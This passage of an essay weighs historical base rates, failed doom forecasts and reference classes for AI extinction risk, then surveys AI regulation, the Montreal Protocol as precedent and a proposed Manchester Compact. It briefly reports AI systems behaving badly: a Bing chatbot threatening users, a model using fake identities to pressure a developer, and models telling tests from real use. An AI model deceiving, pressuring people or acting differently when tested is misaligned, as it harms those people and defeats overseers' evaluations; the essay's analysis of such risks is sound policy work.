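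It is harder still to apply the figure to AI. If AI counts as one product, its chance of doing comparable harm is 1 in 2,700. If 1,000 AI models count as separate products, each with that chance independently of the others, the chance that at least one does such harm is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,700)^1,000 ≈ 31 percent

Neither number is very reliable. AI models share methods and training data, so their risks are not independent. More importantly, a survey of chemicals is not evidence of how dangerous software is. The calculation still helps check the first premise, because it shows that DDT and CFCs are not typical even of chemicals.

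### Predictions of doom that failed

Counting warnings avoids part of this problem, since people have already warned about AI. In his 2025 *Guardian* article *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, David Shariatmadari objects that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never happened. Thomas Malthus expected population growth to outrun the food supply. Many people feared that computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Yudkowsky himself once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010.

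This is a fair reply to a list of ignored warnings, because it uses the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. But people can also prevent a catastrophe by heeding the warning. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before 2000, and nobody can be sure how bad the failures would otherwise have been. Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol prevented the ozone loss that simulations project for a world without it.

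Shariatmadari accepts that someone who has wrongly predicted doom before can still be right. He cites a 2024 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Those who had thought about the question a lot gave a median of 9 percent. That could mean the danger looks worse on closer study, or that worried people spend more time thinking about it.

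To find out how often warnings come true, a researcher needs a list of warnings compiled before the outcomes were clear. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur used 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971 that Edward Lawless had identified earlier. Enough time had passed for Mazur to judge many of them with hindsight.

Among warnings that reached the press in that period, those from scientists working conventionally at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. If the same pattern holds for AI, the survey of researchers should carry more weight than Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

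Unlike a list of disasters, a sample of public warnings includes false alarms, but it leaves out harms that nobody had warned about. CFCs, for example, would not have appeared in such a sample before 1974.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency acknowledges a similar gap in its *Late lessons* reports. In most of the cases they cover, people had early warnings and failed to act. While preparing the 2001 volume, its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but found none of the submissions suitable.

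Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, published in 2013. They counted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more on the scale they used) that the risk was not real.

They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, and finally individual journal articles.

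| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | Autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 88 alleged overreactions included DDT and the destruction of the ozone layer, both of which Hansen and Tickner classified as real risks.

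The American response to swine flu was one of the four confirmed false alarms. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million for vaccine. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the program caused some deaths.

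The mistake about saccharin, a sweetener, came from animal tests. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism was specific to rats. The other two cases were a corn disease that did less damage than the government expected in 1971, and a long reluctance to let companies treat food with radiation.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. They think the decisions on swine flu and saccharin were reasonable given what officials knew at the time.

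The count of four false alarms depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them turned out to be harmless, and governments had acted on each one, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 percent of all cases. Some of the unsettled cases have since become clearer. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

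Some of the cases they classified as real are also doubtful. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox criticized the article that first reported the results, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He argued that its criteria were questionable and labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, Hansen and Tickner list the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, but the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

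The definition also leaves out false alarms that frighten the public without leading to regulation. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. Much larger studies found no link, but the case does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they provide good evidence that many complaints about false alarms are wrong. Their study does not show how often warnings are wrong, because its 88 cases came from complaints, mostly in a few books by critics of regulation, rather than from a complete list of warnings. They also suggest that regulators may rarely act on false alarms because they usually demand a lot of evidence first. If so, the low number of these mistakes is a poor guide to what would happen if regulators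 demanded less evidence.

### Disasters that killed a large share of humanity

Some forecasters start from the size of the disaster instead of the technology. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, builds a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters, and looked for events that killed at least 1 percent of the world's people in less than a decade.

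He found 11 catastrophes since 1500, or about a 2 percent chance of one each year. Their frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so a catastrophe that killed 10 percent would have a probability of about 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years.

If the same rule held up to 100 percent, the chance of extinction over 25 years would be about 0.5 percent. But no event on his list came close to killing everyone, and killing the last survivors is much harder than killing the first tenth. The rate may also have changed since 1500, as major famines, for example, have become much rarer since 1960.

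All 11 catastrophes above the threshold were wars, famines or epidemics. Leaded gasoline, CFCs, DDT and the pigeon hunt all fall far below it. By this measure new technology has a very good record, since none of the many new technologies has directly caused a catastrophe of that size.

Steinhardt finds that many causes of past catastrophes either started out very large, like a change in climate, or had some means of spreading. Diseases spread by copying themselves, and armies by coordinating large numbers of people. AI systems could do both, which very few technologies can. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 percent, for a total of about 15 percent over 25 years.

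His second reference class is the extinction of animals. A species has historically had about a one in a million chance of dying out each year, so about 4 percent of mammals should have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 34 percent did, and human hunting was probably a major cause. Most predators do not exterminate their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce. People could eat many other things, so their numbers did not collapse when their prey became scarce.

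The extra 10 points for AI are Steinhardt's judgment rather than a count. They make up two thirds of his total and depend on how closely AI resembles a disease or an army. The remaining third comes from base rates.

### How the reference class drives the answer

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff compares several reference classes for AI that far exceeds human abilities. The table gives his weighted averages over 50 years.

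| Reference class | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that encounter a much more capable one | Extinction | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | One of them kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He calls the exercise rough and intends it as a starting point for adjustment.

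Estimates vary widely even within one class. In the first class, the highest is 67 percent, the share of large animals that died out soon after people arrived. Others are much lower because they treat humans as an exception among newly capable species. The average also depends on the method used. The ordinary weighted average is 6.69 percent, but the geometric mean, which is less affected by very high values, is 0.52 percent.

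The estimate for inventions may seem the most relevant, but it comes almost entirely from an assumption. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count would give zero. To avoid that, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that effectively starts with half a disaster in one trial. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is:

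0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With seven inventions this gives about 6 percent, and with 81 it gives 0.6 percent, close to the top and bottom of his range for this class. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how finely someone divides the history of technology into separate inventions. Counting nuclear weapons as one threatening invention instead of several raises the estimated risk from AI without any new evidence about AI. The record also could not include a human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

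Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of humanity's current resources AI would control, using comparisons such as the share of land that people use and the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. His averages are about 16 to 26 percent, far above those for extinction. On these figures, people are much more likely to lose much of their control over the world than to die out.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a class that favors its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one a forecaster relies on. This does help, because people who expect disaster are usually thinking of what humans did to other animals, while people who expect safety are usually thinking of earlier inventions.

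Choosing between reference classes requires judging which features cause extinction and whether AI has them. An argument by analogy requires the same judgment, so using a base rate doesn't avoid that judgment.

### Harm from ordinary technological revolutions

People also compare AI to past technological revolutions, which they usually choose for their size rather than because they went wrong. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the largest revolutions harmed most people who lived through them, though their descendants benefited.

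Farming produced more food, but early farmers were often shorter and had worse diets and more infectious disease than the hunter-gatherers before them. According to the essay, this harmful period lasted about 10,000 years. The Industrial Revolution brought jobs and cheap goods, along with dangerous factories, pollution and crowded cities where many children died. That harmful period lasted closer to 100 years, until sanitation and other reforms improved city life.

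Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology and compare it with the Industrial Revolution. Even if the comparison is right, AI could make life worse for a generation or more.

Vaccines and modern sanitation are clear exceptions, because they helped people almost immediately. According to the essay, this is because they do good directly, while technologies that change production or give some groups more power tend to benefit the powerful first. AI seems to be mostly the second kind, although it could also speed up medical research.

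The evidence is thin. It rests mainly on two revolutions, and the essay concedes that such a small sample may tell us little about AI. A longer list, which adds writing, iron and electricity, came from ChatGPT, as did the case that each of these did more harm than good at first. The essay admits that the question that prompted this case was leading. Electricity is a poor example, since it helped most households soon after they got it. Some of the harm in industrial cities also predated industry. Large cities had been unhealthy since Roman times, and poor children had always worked.

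The essay gives odds of two to one that, even if ASI leads to a good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI was clearly harmful for some period along the way. That seems plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make. The human population grew enormously after both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so neither is a precedent for extinction.

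## Policy: what the cases are said to teach about regulating AI

Governments have to decide what to require of AI developers long before anyone settles how often new technologies cause disasters. People cite the historical cases to argue that governments should act on AI before there is proof of harm, and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries can restrict a dangerous technology by treaty.

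### Acting before proof

The argument for acting early goes roughly as follows:

1. Governments waited for strong evidence before they controlled past hazards, and the delay did great damage.
2. The evidence came late partly because the companies selling the product controlled most of the research.
3. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their models.
4. Governments should therefore act on AI before anyone proves that it does serious harm.

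Leaded gasoline supports the first two premises very well. CFCs support them less well, because nobody warned about them before 1974, and the United States then banned most CFC spray cans before anyone had measured a large loss of ozone.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to politicians, academics and investors who want strong evidence before governments pass far-reaching AI rules. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but think the existing evidence is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

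Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

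They propose 15 such measures. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. They would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. Without such requirements, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down, because lawyers warn them that internal documents can lose them lawsuits.

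By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had nine of the measures fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. The United States, Britain and Canada each had only one, a government AI institute. California went further with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents.

Process rules might have helped a lot with leaded gasoline. The 1926 expert committee asked for more research, and the Public Health Service never did that research. A law that made Ethyl pay for independent monitoring would have addressed that failure. Such rules would have helped less with CFCs, because companies could have reported every ton they made without anyone suspecting a threat to ozone.

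One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it, but that is less reassuring for small companies. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This seems right, although officials can also misread evidence, as they did with saccharin.

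They also warn that AI companies could call for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. There is some evidence against one version of this worry, that companies are overwhelming regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, and found that comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of the same length. But the study counted citations in formal comments, and companies can also shape the evidence earlier by paying for research, as Ethyl did.

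### California's historical cases

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), argues that evidence should include predictions as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

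Bommasani and colleagues conclude from three cases of late action that governments should require transparency, protect whistleblowers and have outsiders check companies' claims. The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses persisted even after a student's program got into 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day in 1988. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

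They also describe building codes, seat belts and pesticide regulation as successes. American regulators review studies of a pesticide's toxicity and environmental effects, and reevaluate products as the science changes. Conditional approvals and emergency exemptions help farmers avoid losing crops. California fines people who misuse pesticides and supports farmers who adopt more sustainable methods.

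The DDT case suggests that reviewing a chemical after approval matters more than the first approval. Toxicity tests in the 1940s were unlikely to reveal that DDT thinned falcons' eggshells, which took 20 years to discover. William Ruckelshaus could act in 1972 because the law let him cancel uses that the government had already approved. For AI, this favors rules that let a regulator reopen a decision after a model's release, though the regulator could not recall published weights.

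The California cases are a small, handpicked sample, so they cannot show how often early action is worthwhile. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and they note that a state can regulate pesticides or buildings within its borders much more easily than software. Another difference is that people can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but they cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

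Bommasani was earlier the lead author of an article that Casper and colleagues criticized for vague calls for more evidence and for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Several of the article's authors later worked on the California report, which recommends many of the same measures as Casper and colleagues. People who disagree about how much evidence a ban would need therefore still agree a lot about gathering it.

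### The case against precaution

Acting on the precautionary principle can cost more than it saves. Suppose a rule costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, the danger is real with probability *p*, and waiting for proof would add *D* to the damage if it is. Acting early is then worthwhile, on average, if:

*p* × *D* > *C*

If waiting would add damage worth 100 times the cost of a rule, adopting the rule early is worthwhile when the probability of that damage is above 1 percent. A reporting requirement costs little, so even a small chance of harm can justify it. A ban on training more capable models could cost far more, so its supporters need to show a higher probability of harm or a much larger harm.

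James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, believes that governments underestimate the cost of regulation. In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that rules based on predicted harm stifle innovation and deter small companies in particular. He blames digital regulation for slow growth in France and Germany, but this is weak evidence because many other things also affected growth there. Lewis also doubted that AI would ever be capable of independent planning and deception, but Claude Mythos 5 has since used fake identities to pressure a software developer.

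Early rules can also miss the real danger. If the US government had required safety tests for new refrigerants in 1930, CFC-12 would have passed, since it was neither flammable nor very toxic. A precautionary ban on the older refrigerants would have made companies adopt CFCs even faster. Similarly, an AI system could meet the requirements of a law written around bioweapons and hacking and still be dangerous in some other way.

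In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is a personal judgment, because AI has no useful reference class and there is no precise model of how a catastrophe would happen. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

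Their main practical worry is that drastic measures would backfire. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses to build it or bans on publishing model weights. If only a few companies could build advanced models, many products would depend on the same ones, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that used it. Fewer outside researchers could study the models' safety. Defenders might also lose tools they need, while determined criminals could still train their own models.

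Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage when something goes wrong. They would strengthen defenses against hacking and screen orders for the materials used in bioweapons. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and other policies that produce evidence, so they agree with much of what Casper and colleagues propose.

Resilience works best if people notice the harm and survive it. CFCs show the limits of this approach, because those already in the air kept doing damage after governments responded. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, including the open release of models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course, but that is hard once people have downloaded a model. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma, which they do not resolve in their essay.

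Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence because they consider extinction very likely on the current path. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, they write that they "aren't advocates of the precautionary principle" and are not warning about a fringe risk. Showing that precaution is often too expensive therefore does not answer them. A critic has to dispute that extinction is very likely, a claim they defend with an argument about how AI works rather than with the history of lead or CFCs.

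### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The hopeful argument has a simpler structure:

1. The world agreed to restrict CFCs, which were useful, profitable and in use everywhere.
2. The conditions that made this possible also hold for advanced AI, or governments could create them.
3. The world could therefore restrict dangerous AI by treaty.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites the Montreal Protocol in support of a proposal to allow only one international laboratory to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would be banned from training any model with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

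Hausenloy and colleagues also mention leaded gasoline as a technology that deliberate policy replaced with a safer one. This is true but leaves out the 60 years of delay and the help from the catalytic converter. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for the ban they propose but a poor one for the laboratory, since governments never gave one institution a monopoly on refrigerants. They set aside whether their plan is politically feasible, so they do not defend the second premise.

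alexbaxter1, in *The architecture of the threshold*, suggests a treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol that would control computing power instead of a chemical. A speaker presenting a treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* cites the Protocol alongside the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but warns that these precedents don't mean such a treaty would be normal or easy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses CFCs only as a precedent for the pollution from AI's energy use, and uses the Chilean military coup of 1973 as the precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI.

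Some retellings make the agreement sound easier than it was. Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025) describes all 198 UN members coming together in Montreal two years after the ozone hole was discovered. Only about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the treaty in 1987, and it did not yet require a full phase-out.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

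A few companies control most AI computing power, much as a few controlled CFC production. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in a 2026 speech to London Tech Week that five companies control 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. The most advanced chips are also hard to make. But the knowledge of how to train models is widespread, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that they would have to keep lowering their proposed limit on computing power. The most capable models probably have few producers today, but this becomes less true each year.

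DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, but nobody has a safer technology that does everything advanced AI is supposed to do. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer designs may be less capable and lose out in a competitive market. But if a treaty limited only new models, people could keep the AI they already use and would give up only future improvements, which is easier than giving up a refrigerator. AI companies would still resist, because investors have paid for those improvements.

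**Measurable harm.** Chemists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere, and by 1987 their models of ozone loss roughly agreed. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control, and AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Compliance may be easier to measure, since large data centers are conspicuous and governments could track chips. But air monitoring can't detect illegal training the way it can detect illegal CFC production.

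The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade made staying out costly. Greg Wilson's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) gives even more credit to the fund that paid for substitutes in developing countries. An AI treaty could deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join and share the benefits of AI with those that did. This could work on most countries, but not on the United States or China, whose cooperation a treaty would need most.

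**Benefits to a country acting alone.** The economist Scott Barrett stressed this condition in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), using EPA estimates from the 1980s. These put the cost of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths over more than a century. Cutting CFCs alone would still have gained the country about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The United States therefore had a good reason to act whatever other countries did, and trade measures then discouraged them from taking advantage of its restraint.

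This last condition is the weakest for AI. A country that cuts its CFCs removes part of the damage, but if a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, a country that stopped would still be in danger from those that continued. It would also fear falling behind. A halt by the leading country might slow the others, because they copy its methods, but nobody has credible estimates of the benefit. If several governments came to believe the danger was real, each would gain from stopping together, but they would then face the harder problem of trusting one another.

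*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster than the environmental problems that treaties have dealt with, involves more kinds of organizations and has more immediate effects on competition. The CFC treaty let members tighten its limits as the science developed, and that feature still seems worth copying. An AI agreement could start with reporting and add limits later, though it would have to move much faster.

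### Do visible incidents prompt action?

Some people expect a frightening but limited AI disaster to create the political will that is missing today. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists 12 events in other fields that activists used to argue for new policies. They include nuclear accidents, an oil spill, unethical medical experiments and the discovery of the ozone hole.

The strength of the response had little to do with the amount of harm. The radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 did too little harm to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on risky virus research by the end of 2023. The United States did not restrict federal funding for such research until May 2025. Responses can also be misdirected. Mad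 cow disease had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but it contributed to European opposition to them.

The list cannot show how often warnings lead to action, because forgotten events are unlikely to be on it. AI Impacts also cautions that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly. It credits the ozone hole with the Vienna Convention, which came first, and so overstates the hole's influence. The hole helped along a process that had already begun, as Three Mile Island did when regulation was already getting stricter.

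The response to the AI incidents of 2026 looks similar so far. A cyberattack in November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not identified who they were. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

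Burnham cited the attack in calling for international rules, but he relied mainly on a forecast from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute had written to him that AI companies were getting closer to systems that improve themselves without human involvement. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Britain had set up the institute in 2023, long before these incidents, so it already had officials who could interpret them.

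### The Manchester Compact

Proposals for international control range from loose cooperation to a complete halt. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, finds that people who want firm limits mostly favor treaties. Others consider a treaty infeasible in the short to medium term and would rather coordinate through existing institutions.

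The most prominent government proposal is Burnham's "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign at a summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

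The disclosure and checking are process rules much like those of Casper and colleagues. Burnham's office has not announced limits on computing power, trade measures or a fund, so the compact currently resembles the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol. Such a compact could still be useful, since the Vienna meeting also set a timetable for a binding agreement. But if METR's current growth estimate holds, the length of the tasks AI models can do will grow about sevenfold before the Manchester summit. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until then to act.

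At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI with human oversight and a ban on using AI for crime and terrorism, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. The United States did not attend the summit or join its declaration, but it planned to make AI a focus of the 2026 summit. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* took this as a sign that the United States might still cooperate.

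President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In November he accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports. The United States acted very differently in the ozone talks, when it was home to the largest CFC producer and pushed other countries toward a treaty.
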